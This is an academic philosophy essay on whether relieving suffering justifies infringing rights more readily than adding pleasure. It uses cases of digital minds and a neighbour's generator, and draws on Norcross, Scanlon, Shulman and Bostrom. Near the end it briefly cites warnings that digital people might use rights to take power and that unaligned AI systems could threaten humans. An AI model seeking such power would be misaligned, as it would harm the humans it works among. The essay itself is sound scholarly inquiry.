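| Who competes with Jones | Claims that count | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| A million viewers, 1 each | Only Jones's, since 1 is less than 20 | Free Jones |
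| Ten engineers with burns, 30 each | All of them | Help the engineers, since 300 is more than 100 |
| One viewer who would gain 1,000 | Only the viewer's, since 100 is less than 200 | Keep broadcasting |

In the last row, the rule works against its purpose. The viewer is already perfectly contented, but she has the most at stake, so Jones's pain doesn't count. It wouldn't count even if a hundred people were in his position, with claims totalling 10,000. Voorhoeve's cases are about treating illness, and he doesn't discuss a viewer like this one. But he does say that a large gain to someone moderately well off can create a stronger claim than a smaller gain to someone badly off. Thomson's refusal to add gains across people has a similar limitation, because it doesn't limit the weight of one very large gain.

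Voorhoeve's test of permissible self-concern gives a better result than a fixed fraction. Jones surely has no duty to endure an hour of shocks to make a contented stranger ecstatic, so his claim counts against hers. A hundred people like him would then outweigh her, though Jones alone would still lose by 100 to 1,000. But the natural explanation of why Jones may refuse is that nobody has to suffer badly for the sake of other people's pure benefits, however large. That is very close to the asymmetry, so a rule that relies on it does not explain the asymmetry away.

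### Chains of small trade-offs

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that a chain of comparisons undermines limits of this kind. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues through more severe injuries to some form of mutilation that, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who denies this conclusion must reject either transitivity or one of the comparisons.

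Norcross's chain contains only harms, but one more link would extend it to pure benefits. Hardly anyone would interrupt a World Cup final for a billion people to spare one viewer a mild headache. If that many missed pleasures are worse than a headache, then by the chain's reasoning, enough of them must also be worse than a death.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a second argument, which replaces the long chain with two steps. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die. It is also better that five million people run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours. So one death is better than five million such headaches. We could make the same argument about concerts, because people accept small risks of dying on the roads to hear music they love.

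But a concertgoer chooses to take a risk for her own enjoyment, whereas the neighbour in *Top-up* bears a loss for the sake of others without agreeing to it. Norcross's conclusions are about which outcomes are better, and he directs them at consequentialists. He grants that someone who believes in constraints could accept his ranking and still forbid killing one person to prevent the headaches. His chain therefore undermines the claim that small benefits have no weight when we compare outcomes, but it doesn't establish how much weight they have against a right.

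Norcross's criticism of Larry Temkin also creates a problem for anyone who wants to cap the total weight of benefits. Temkin suggests that two years of torture might score seven for badness, while a hangnail scores at most one however long it lasts. Norcross considers a series of very long lives, each with slightly milder pain than the last but for twice as long. If each life is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising, so a life with only hangnail pain cannot score as low as one. A cap therefore requires some step at which doubling the duration no longer makes up for a slight drop in intensity. A defender of the asymmetry could put that step where pain ends and pleasure begins. But then the badness of an itch too faint to scratch could add up without limit, even though the value of years of joy would be capped.

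Voorhoeve's main reply to the chain is that what we ought to do depends on all the available options. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh those cases of paraplegia. Suppose also that a lost finger counts against paraplegia but not against death. If our only options are to prevent the paraplegia or save the fingers, we should save the fingers. If saving one person from dying is a third option, the fingers no longer count, and we should prevent the paraplegia.

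Critics find it strange that the possibility of saving the dying person should affect our choice when we aren't going to save him either way. Voorhoeve answers with an example. A woman with a spare room would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker, and she may, because taking one in would be more than duty requires. Then an old acquaintance asks to stay, as she once promised he could. She may not break the promise just to keep her privacy, but she may break it to house the asylum seeker, and since she must now share her home anyway, she does. The acquaintance's request changes what she should do, even though she doesn't grant it, because it rules out living alone. Voorhoeve thinks the dying person's claim can rule out an option in the same way.

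Derek Parfit's argument about repeated choices is harder to answer. The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) discusses sparing one person a year of pain when a million others would each suffer a minute of pain as a result. If we made that choice once for each of a million people, everybody would avoid a year of pain but suffer nearly two years of it, one minute at a time. A commenter objects that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is fine by itself, as with fifty doses of a painkiller taken in a row. The reply is that the effect of each dose depends on the earlier ones, whereas the value of each trade-off seems independent of the others.

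The argument applies to pure benefits too. If a million people each had an accident like Jones's during a different match, and the others missed fifteen minutes of television each time to spare the victim, each person would miss more than 28 years of television to avoid an hour of shocks. Most people would prefer the shocks. So even small enjoyments spread over many people must count for something against pain, at least when the same people would gain and lose over time. The neighbour in *Top-up*, however, has no prospect of a later gain.

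### Urgency

Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975) suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on size. He argues that the strength of a person's claim on others doesn't depend only on how strongly she wants something. Someone might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't mean he has as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help in getting enough to eat. On this view, claims based on deprivation are more *urgent* than claims to further enjoyment, even if the people making them want help equally badly.

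The monument case supports the asymmetry less than it seems to, because the builder values something that most other people don't care about. Nearly everyone wants happiness, however, and each mind in *Top-up* would gain ten units of good experience. We therefore can't justify refusing to help them by saying that they merely have unusual tastes.

If an urgent claim is just a claim to have some harm prevented or removed, urgency restates the asymmetry without giving a reason for it. But urgency might instead depend on how badly off someone is, as it partly does in Voorhoeve's rule. Urgency in this second sense could give a reason for the asymmetry, and the two senses sometimes lead to different verdicts.

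Suppose Ruth has been in pain all her life and her wellbeing is at minus thirty. A treatment could reduce her pain by ten units, or a concert could give her ten units of joy and leave the pain as it is. Either would bring her to minus twenty. The asymmetry favours the treatment because the concert is a pure benefit, even though Ruth is equally badly off in both cases. Borrowing a neighbour's radio without asking so that Ruth can hear the concert seems easier to defend than doing so for Tara, who is already contented. If so, how badly off people are makes a difference that the asymmetry does not explain.

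The two ideas can also differ about someone who is doing very well. Suppose a toothache has lowered a happy man's well-being from seventy to sixty. Curing it removes a harm, but he isn't badly off, so his claim is not very urgent on the second interpretation. It still seems easier to justify taking a neighbour's painkillers for him than taking her chocolates to give him ten units of pleasure. If that judgment is right, urgency doesn't fully replace the asymmetry. The judgment is fairly weak, though, and some people will think that a man doing so well should buy his own painkillers.

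Even if we give extra weight to people who are badly off, a large enough benefit can still override the neighbour's claim, just as it can if we discount pure benefits. To prevent this, we would have to give relieving deprivation absolute priority over providing enjoyment. We would then have to let a billion people miss the World Cup to spare one person in misery a moment's discomfort.

Scanlon's argument also concerns only what people can ask others to do for them. Whether anyone may take what a person ought to give is a separate question, as with donating blood. Urgency might therefore explain why the neighbour in *Relief* ought to offer his generator without explaining why the technician may take it.

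### Gains, losses and reference points

The psychological explanation starts from *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy a gain of the same size. For example, many people refuse a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100. Loss aversion is part of *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. On this theory, people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point, and describing the outcome differently can change that point.

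In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 students could choose a programme that would save 200 people, or one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 read that under one programme 400 people would die, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble, although the two pairs of programmes had the same outcomes.

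The result shows that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses, though it doesn't directly measure how much more a loss matters than a gain. It also shows that a moral judgment about hundreds of lives can depend on wording, which should make us less confident of our reactions to invented cases.

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory*, uses prospect theory to challenge Warren Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In one of Quinn's cases, rescuers can save five people only by leaving another person to die elsewhere. In a second case, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people think the rescuers may leave the one person to die but may not drive over the trapped man. Horowitz suggests that we take the first person's death as the reference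 point, so not saving him withholds a gain, but take the trapped man's survival as the reference point, so killing him is a loss. If so, the intuition may reflect how we classify the outcomes as gains or losses rather than a moral difference between them.

Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, replies that the distinction between losing and not gaining is not the same as the distinction between harming and not aiding. If nobody warns a healthy man about a falling rock, he loses his life, but the bystanders have only failed to aid him. If somebody locks a poor woman out of the room where she was about to collect a prize, he has interfered with her, although she only fails to gain. If we still judge interfering more harshly than failing to help, we can't just be responding to losses.

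Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective Moral Equilibrium and Psychological Theory*, argues that Horowitz overlooks how people reflect on their first reactions to cases, considering what might have produced those reactions and whether they still endorse them. Dreisbach, in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, argues that nobody has shown that prospect theory explains moral decisions better than its rivals do.

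Horowitz's argument is about the distinction between harming and not aiding, so it does not automatically extend to the asymmetry. As with Ruth's treatment, we would see the pain in *Relief* as a loss and the extra enjoyment in *Top-up* as a gain only if our reference point were zero rather than how the minds are already doing. We would then have to explain why people use zero as the reference point, and they may do so because they already think that pain gives others a special reason to help.

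The generator cases also differ from the disease problem in a more basic way, because they describe different facts. The minds are suffering in *Relief* but not in *Top-up*. Tversky and Kahneman described the same outcomes twice, so at least one group's preference depended on the wording, which should not matter. Framing would be a better explanation if redescribing *Top-up* changed our judgment of it. We could say, for instance, that the minds will be deprived of ten units of happiness each unless somebody fetches a generator. The new wording will probably make the taking sound a little better to most people, but still harder to defend than in *Relief*.

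### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tried to measure how people weigh suffering against happiness. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans online to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and others as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Other participants imagined that everyone had the same mixture of both feelings over a lifetime, and said about 75% of that time would have to be happy. The results came from 474 people in total.

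The researchers point out that participants may simply have thought torture is more intense than falling in love. So in a second study, with 356 people, they used a scale from minus 100 to plus 100 and varied whether the happiness and suffering were extreme or mild. The table compares the average answers with the share of happy people at which total welfare becomes positive, if mild happiness or suffering counts as 1 and extreme as 100.

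| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people that participants required | Share at which the total becomes positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | Just over 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | Just over 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | Just over 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | Just under 1% |

The results for unequal intensities suggest that participants weren't adding up welfare. They accepted a world with 18% of its people in the worst suffering imaginable and everyone else barely happy, but rejected one in which 40% were blissful and the rest very slightly unhappy. The results for equal intensities look like evidence for the weak form of the asymmetry. If participants were adding up welfare, a unit of happiness counted for about 0.4 of a unit of suffering at the extremes, and for about 0.55 when both were mild. We can't use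 these figures to set the discount on pure benefits, because they depend on participants having added up welfare.

The study also asked only which worlds are good, and Caviola and colleagues stress that judging an outcome is different from judging an act that would bring it about. They describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman that is closer to the question about rights. Fourteen people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. Nobody was willing to press it. When asked how much pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer anyone gave in the first version was 800 minutes. In the second, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

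Those answers fit the strong form, but the study had only fourteen participants and lacked a crucial comparison. Participants might also have refused to cause a minute of pain to spare other people ten minutes of pain. If so, they were objecting to hurting someone, and the kind of good made no difference.

Other evidence suggests that people dislike doing any harm, regardless of the amount. Across six studies with 2,152 participants, Berman and Kupor, in *Moral Choice When Harming Is Unavoidable*, found that people strongly prefer to avoid harming anyone when they can. Their aversion to harm is much weaker when every option involves some harm and they must choose between less harm for less benefit and more harm for more benefit. The people who refused to press Rozin and Royzman's button had the option of doing nothing, so their refusal may partly reflect a wish to avoid doing any harm themselves.

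A better test of the asymmetry would keep the harm fixed and change only the good it achieves. *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) instead varied the kind of harm, comparing judgments about trolley problems involving money, emotional distress, injury and death. An experiment modelled on the generator cases could give half its participants *Relief* and the other half *Top-up*, and vary both the wording and the size of the gain. If the difference between the groups disappeared when the wording changed, we would have good reason to distrust the asymmetry. If it survived, we would know that people really do distinguish relieving pain from adding happiness. They might still be wrong to do so, since most people can easily recall a bad pain but may never have felt an equally strong pleasure.

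## Suffering and contented digital minds compared

Many people may never have felt a pleasure as strong as a bad pain, perhaps because human brains cannot produce one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest an evolutionary reason. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no meal or mating gains it nearly as much as quickly. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Someone engineering a mind would not have to copy this imbalance, and Shulman and Bostrom think it might be possible to build a mind whose pleasures were as good as the worst torment is bad.

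People who doubt that any pleasure could be as good as ending torture may therefore be right about human pleasures. But if an engineered mind could feel a pleasure that good, a defender of the asymmetry would have to say that providing it justifies less infringement of rights than ending torture does, even though the two gains are equal.

### How digital minds could gain more

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being from the same resources than humans do. Some depend on a particular theory of well-being. If well-being means getting what one wants, for example, it would be easy to satisfy a mind that wanted only to have a red button pressed at least once. Others apply more widely. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Engineers could also leave out boredom and tolerance, which make human pleasures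 fade.

Speed could make an even larger difference. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands or perhaps millions of times as fast as human ones, and that we should measure their lives in subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would experience about five and a half years in a weekend.

The list also includes the ease of copying software. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, objects that copying makes digital minds numerous without making any one of them a super-beneficiary. This matters for rights because a ban on adding up small gains protects the neighbour against many minds that each gain a little, but not against a single super-beneficiary. The post also doubts that some conscious minds can feel more intense pleasure than others.

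Experts disagree about whether super-beneficiaries will matter in practice. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some participants doubted that welfare would grow in proportion to computing power, and others questioned whether "1,000 times" is meaningful in this context.

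Copying and speed could multiply suffering as easily as happiness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AI systems could suffer on an unprecedented scale for these reasons. Metzinger names four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, and thinks developers could eliminate the risk by reliably avoiding any one of them. Digital minds might then be contented but unable to suffer, so cases like *Top-up* could arise but cases like *Relief* could not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds that conscious systems that cannot suffer might still flourish and so deserve moral consideration.

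### Claims on things that nobody owns

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism also have reason to worry about super-beneficiaries. Even if nobody infringed a human right, humans could lose out because digital minds had stronger claims to state aid and scarce resources. In their example of a universal basic income, if everyone received the same amount, a rapidly multiplying population of digital minds could push the payment below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead tried to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to the digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

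The forum post replies that treating people fairly doesn't require paying them all the same. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. Governments could likewise pay humans more because humans need more to survive. This is a good answer to the worry about equal payments, but it doesn't address what a government should do when it cannot afford to keep everyone alive.

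The asymmetry concerns infringing rights, so it doesn't directly apply to money that nobody yet has a right to. We may still have reason to relieve suffering before adding happiness, as the technician did when she owned the generator. The forum post suggests that super-beneficiaries have a weaker claim to other people's resources because they are unlikely to face death or serious suffering without those resources. But Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which firms routinely erase outdated minds to make room for newer ones. Those minds would be mature and capable of long lives but about to die, so their claims would be more like those of people who need rescuing than those of the minds in *Top-up*.

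Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Someone who adds up welfare would find this almost as good as giving the minds everything. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, humans might also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves. The forum post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not spelling out their argument for the 90% figure. The argument presumably assumes that more wealth does little for people who are already very rich. If they are right, the minds could flourish without anyone taking the homes and generators that humans already own. The hard cases are those in which a mind and a human need the same thing at the same time.

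### Five uses for the generator

We can now vary what happens to the minds while keeping the total gain the same. Suppose the building runs eight minds, which will all end painlessly when its owner closes it in a month. One unit of good is one point on the well-being scale for that month. If the technician takes the generator for the weekend, the neighbour will lose two units in spoiled food. As before, suppose overriding a claim takes five times as much good as its holder would lose, so the technician must do at least ten units of good.

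- ***Relief*:** A fault has put the minds in pain, and repairing it would raise each from minus ten to zero.
- ***Top-up*:** The minds are contented, and a richer environment would raise each from ten to twenty.
- ***Power cut*:** The minds already have the richer environment. The mains supply has failed, and without the generator each will fall from twenty to ten.
- ***Deletion*:** The minds are contented at ten, but without the generator the power cut will painlessly erase them this weekend.
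- ***Creation*:** The minds do not exist yet. The generator would start eight of them, and each would live for the month at ten.

Each mind gains ten units in the first four cases, for a total of eighty, well above the threshold of ten. On Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis, the taking is only just permissible, because the largest gain to any one mind is exactly ten. *Creation* also adds eighty units of happiness to the world, but whether it benefits anyone is a separate question.

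*Relief* removes a harm on all three accounts of harm, provided that the fault made the minds worse off than before. *Top-up* prevents a harm only on the counterfactual account. The table treats *Top-up* as a pure benefit because the counterfactual account leaves no pure benefits for the asymmetry to apply to.

| | Does taking the generator avert a harm? | Filter | Discount (one tenth) | Like-for-like |
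|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Relief* | Yes | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| *Top-up* | Only on the counterfactual account | Forbidden | Forbidden (8 is less than 10) | Permitted |
| *Power cut* | Yes on the historical and counterfactual accounts; on the noncomparative account, only if the loss is itself a harm | Permitted only if the loss is a harm | Permitted only if the loss is a harm | Permitted |
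| *Deletion* | Yes on the counterfactual account, and on a noncomparative account that lists death as a harm | Permitted only if deletion is a harm | Permitted only if deletion is a harm | Permitted |
| *Creation* | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted only if creating happiness counts as a gain |

Someone who rejects the asymmetry reaches the same verdicts as the like-for-like rule, because only food is at stake. The discount's verdict on *Top-up* depends on how many minds are in the building. With two more, the discounted gain would reach ten and the taking would be permissible.

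The causal conditions don't distinguish the five cases. In all of them, the technician never redirects a threat, and the food spoils because of the means he uses, not the good he achieves. Besides, Thomson and Kamm meant their conditions to apply to killing and serious injury, not spoiled food.

Making the totals equal understates what is usually at stake in cases like *Deletion*. These minds lose only a month, because the building is about to close. If they could otherwise have run for fifty years, the gain from saving them would be 600 times as large, and the discount would easily permit taking the generator even if their deletion were only a missed benefit. The filter would still forbid taking it unless deletion is a harm, which is the same difficulty that arises with saving lives.

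It may also be unclear whether a mind has been lost. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that a person could survive as a computer emulation of her brain, much as people survive a coma. If so, a contented mind whose files are saved on a disk may only be paused. It loses little if someone runs it again next year, but if nobody ever does, the pause is as bad for it as deletion.

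The minds might also have rights. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems are well on the way to the higher cognitive capacities that, on one view, give human beings their special dignity. It warns that a framework based only on sentience would give such systems a lower standing than they are entitled to. If the minds in *Deletion* had a right to life, the owner could not erase them just to save electricity. But this right would not entitle them to the neighbour's generator if a power cut threatened them, just as the right to life of Thomson's patient Alfred gives him no claim to another man's heart.

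*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that there is a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power. Digital minds with money could often rent a generator in a case like *Top-up*, just as contented people usually pay for things that would make them happier. They can't do so in *Top-up* because nobody can reach the neighbour to agree a price.

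### When the neighbour loses more than food

Suppose the neighbour is at home but unconscious after an operation, and the generator runs a heater beside his bed. If the technician takes it, the neighbour will get frostbite and be six points worse off for two months. That is a loss of twelve units, so it would take sixty units to override his claim. If the generator instead runs his ventilator, and he would lose thirty years of life at sixty points without it, the loss is 21,600 units and it would take 108,000 to override his claim.

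| What the neighbour loses | Good needed | *Relief* | *Top-up*, with benefits at full weight | *Top-up*, under the filter or discount | *Top-up*, under like-for-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Health (frostbite) | 60 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Life | 108,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

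Under the like-for-like rule, the verdict on *Top-up* changes when the loss is frostbite, because extra enjoyment cannot outweigh an injury. Many people would probably agree that enough enjoyment might excuse spoiling a man's food, but not injuring him while he lies unconscious.

The verdict that the technician may cause frostbite in *Relief* depends on adding up the minds' pain. The High-Threshold Thesis forbids causing the frostbite, since no single mind gains sixty units. If frostbite is a serious enough harm, Kamm's principle forbids it too, because the injury results from taking the heater's power rather than from the minds' relief. On either view, the technician must leave the heater running in both cases, and we don't need the asymmetry to explain why.

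A different case avoids the causal problem. Computers give off heat when they run, so a digital mind's experience could harm someone directly. Suppose the technician uses his own generator, but the servers will get hot enough to burn the unconscious neighbour through the wall. In *Relief*, they will heat up because the minds are running normally again, free of pain, and in *Top-up* because the minds are enjoying themselves more intensely. In both cases the good itself causes the burn, as it did when the cured patients' breathing stirred up germs. It still seems much worse to burn him to increase the minds' enjoyment than to end their pain. The injury, the size of the gain and the way the injury comes about are the same in both cases, so this comparison supports the asymmetry better than one in which only food is lost.

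With 10,800 minds in pain, the gains in *Relief* would total 108,000 units. An opponent of the asymmetry who adds gains across minds must therefore also allow the technician to unplug the ventilator so that 10,800 contented minds can have a better month. Software is easy to copy, so one building might hold this many minds. Opponents can avoid this result by adopting the High-Threshold Thesis, but then no number of minds in pain could justify unplugging the ventilator either.

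### Why creating happy minds is a separate question

If the generator stays in the shed, eight minds are less happy than they could have been in *Top-up*, but nobody is worse off in *Creation*, because the minds never exist. So someone can reject the asymmetry and allow the taking in *Top-up*, but forbid it in *Creation*. Conversely, a person might think that new happy lives make the world much better, but that no pure benefit can justify infringing a right.

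Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". They object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The forum post argues that this objection conflates two claims. The first is that creating happy people is neutral, and the second is that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. The climate example counts against the second claim, but someone can reject that claim and still accept the first.

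Many people think it is wrong to create miserable minds but neutral to create happy ones. This asymmetry is easy to confuse with the one about rights, but it concerns the reasons for and against bringing someone into existence, whereas *Relief* and *Top-up* both involve minds that already exist.

*Deletion* and *Creation* have the same totals, but losing good life seems worse than nobody ever having it, as in McMahan's example of killing a person of sixty. If a firm erased eight contented minds and started eight equally happy new ones, the first eight would seem to have a serious complaint. Anyone who agrees should expect saving existing minds to justify more than creating new ones does.

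Copying makes it harder to distinguish *Creation* from *Top-up*. Suppose the technician cannot make the contented minds happier but can run a second copy of each. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If the copy is a new person, making it is a version of *Creation*. If it is the same person, making it looks more like *Top-up*, because someone who already exists gets twice as much happy experience.

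Even if creating happy people is neutral, the technician could run the existing minds faster. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the extra experience then goes to individuals who already exist. Super-beneficiaries could therefore still gain a great deal from the neighbour's property.

### One mind with a great deal to gain

Suppose the building runs only one contented mind, which thinks a million times as fast as a human. The richer environment would raise its wellbeing from ten to twenty for the month, which it would experience as a million months. If subjective time is the right measure, it gains ten million units. A discount of nine tenths leaves one million, far more than the 108,000 needed to override the neighbour's claim to his life, so the technician could unplug the ventilator to make one contented mind happier.

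Limits on adding up small gains don't protect the neighbour when one mind receives the whole gain, and rules that ignore weak claims may make things worse for him. He is safe only if the filter is correct, enjoyment can never outweigh a death, the weight of benefits has a cap, or his claim to life is maximally stringent. A million times human speed is the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but even at a thousand times, the discounted gain would be 1,000 units, enough to justify giving him frostbite.

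In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell gives a reason to doubt that so much extra happiness can be worth so much. He thinks it would be irrational to trade fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or immediate death. If so, a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty, perhaps because most of the projects that matter to us fit within a normal lifespan. A dislike of gambling with one's life could also explain the choice. But if there is a limit to how well off anyone can be, as Chappell suggests there may be, the mind in the building might gain far less than ten million units.

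Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Chappell thinks there is no such limit on how bad suffering can be. Past a certain point, then, relieving suffering could do more good than any pure benefit. This would help explain why people refuse to sacrifice others to a happy super-beneficiary, but it would not support the asymmetry, which compares gains of equal size. It also doesn't explain *Top-up*, where the minds are only moderately happy and have a month to live.

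Chappell's main example reverses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Chappell's monster starts out in terrible agony. He supposes that resources which would relieve a human of mild suffering for a week would relieve the monster of torturous agony for a year. If nobody yet owns the resources, he finds it very plausible that the monster should get all of them. If other people already own them and would die without them, he finds the utilitarian view that they should give up everything much less obviously correct, but still defensible. He suggests that resistance to this view may reflect an unjustified bias towards those who happen to be well placed already.

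He explains the difference between the two monsters by a limit on happiness or by the idea that benefits matter more to those who are worse off, not by a distinction between harms and benefits. He also sets rights aside in his main case, so we can learn little from it about infringing them. But the case does show that the asymmetry can protect humans only to a limited extent, because even if it could protect the neighbour from a happy super-beneficiary, it wouldn't protect him from one in agony.

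### If equal gains justify equally

The simplest objection to the asymmetry is that a ten-unit gain matters equally whoever receives it. Suppose a mind will spend this month in pain and next month contented, and the technician can help it only once. He can raise its welfare from minus ten to zero this month or from ten to twenty next month. If the mind fully understands both experiences and does not care which he chooses, it seems odd for him to insist that relief matters more. If it strongly prefers relief, perhaps the two gains were never equal, and we have mistaken a larger gain for a different kind of gain.

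A defender can answer that the value of a gain to someone does not settle what she may impose on others to get it. But the mind's happiness is not an unusual taste, as the wish to build a monument is in Scanlon's example, so the defender still has to explain why relieving suffering is special. One possible explanation is Shiffrin's idea that pain makes someone endure her life instead of directing it. This would apply to digital minds only if their pain interfered with their agency in the same way, and engineers might be able to build minds whose pain did not.

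People who give equal gains equal weight can still reject utilitarianism and hold that rights have high thresholds and that some rights can never be overridden. But they cannot allow the burning in *Relief* and forbid it in *Top-up* just because one ends pain and the other adds pleasure.

### Whether digital suffering could outweigh a human life

Others think that no amount of digital suffering could justify killing a human being. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) takes a similar-sounding position, but about what to do when we don't know whether a system can suffer. It recommends presuming that AI systems are not conscious unless compelling evidence proves otherwise, and putting the risks to humanity first. The technician in the generator cases knows whether the system can suffer, so the presumption does not apply.

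Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If so, someone who would unplug the ventilator to end the suffering of enough humans, but never to end the same suffering in digital minds, needs a reason other than the minds' being digital. One possible reason is that we owe more to members of our own community, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might join it as colleagues or assistants.

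A more consistent version holds that no amount of suffering in anyone could justify killing an innocent person. Thomson's view of the claim to life implies this, so the position need not rest on prejudice. It is still hard to accept in extreme cases. To a digital mind running at a million times human speed, a weekend of torment would seem to last almost 5,500 years. Some people will think that even this could not justify unplugging a stranger's ventilator, but they are no longer obviously right.

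There is a strong case for a rule against killing humans to relieve digital suffering, even if such killings could in principle be justified. Nobody can yet measure how much a digital mind suffers, and a fast mind's supposed suffering could be large enough to outweigh almost anything. A small mistake about how its experience works could then lead us to kill someone for nothing. The same uncertainty is a much weaker objection to borrowing someone's generator without permission.

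### Creating suffering to obtain resources

If preventing suffering can justify taking things from others when creating happiness cannot, people who want those things have a reason to create minds that suffer. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *So here's a question for anyone who thinks the concept of a utility monster is coherent and/or plausible* describes a hypothetical innocent being that suffers unimaginably unless someone gives it five dollars. We would want to protect it if it existed, but we would rather it did not exist. A dishonest company could make thousands of such beings so that other people would pay to prevent their suffering.

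The owner of the building in *Top-up* could do something similar without setting out to torture anyone. He could redesign the contented minds to crave the richer environment and feel distress without it, which would turn *Top-up* into *Relief*. If losses count as harms, he could also give the minds a day's free trial of the richer environment and then switch it off. They would then be losing something they had, as in *Power cut*, and paying for one day's electricity could be enough to make it permissible to use the neighbour's generator.

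Part of the answer is that whoever deliberately caused the suffering should bear the cost of ending it. The technician should use the owner's equipment before he touches the neighbour's, and if he has to take the neighbour's generator, the owner should pay for it. This removes most of the profit from causing the suffering, as long as someone can find the owner and he has the money. If not, the minds are still in pain through no fault of their own, and it would be cruel to leave them that way to deter others.

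Giving benefits equal weight would not remove the incentive to create suffering minds, but people could then obtain resources by creating happy minds instead. The asymmetry rewards only the creation of suffering, which is a reasonable objection to using it as a public rule but less clearly an objection to it as a moral claim. Similarly, paying ransoms encourages kidnapping, which may be a good reason not to pay, but it doesn't show that a hostage's suffering matters less than anyone else's.

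It would be better to control which minds people create. Bostrom and Shulman propose trying not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created, because a designer could engineer their approval. They also think society must regulate the creation of AI systems to prevent lives that are not good enough, and might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that people have less reason to make them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that once we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to both treat them well and avoid making unaligned systems that threaten us. If so, it is best to prevent a conflict between the minds and the neighbour before anyone switches the minds on.
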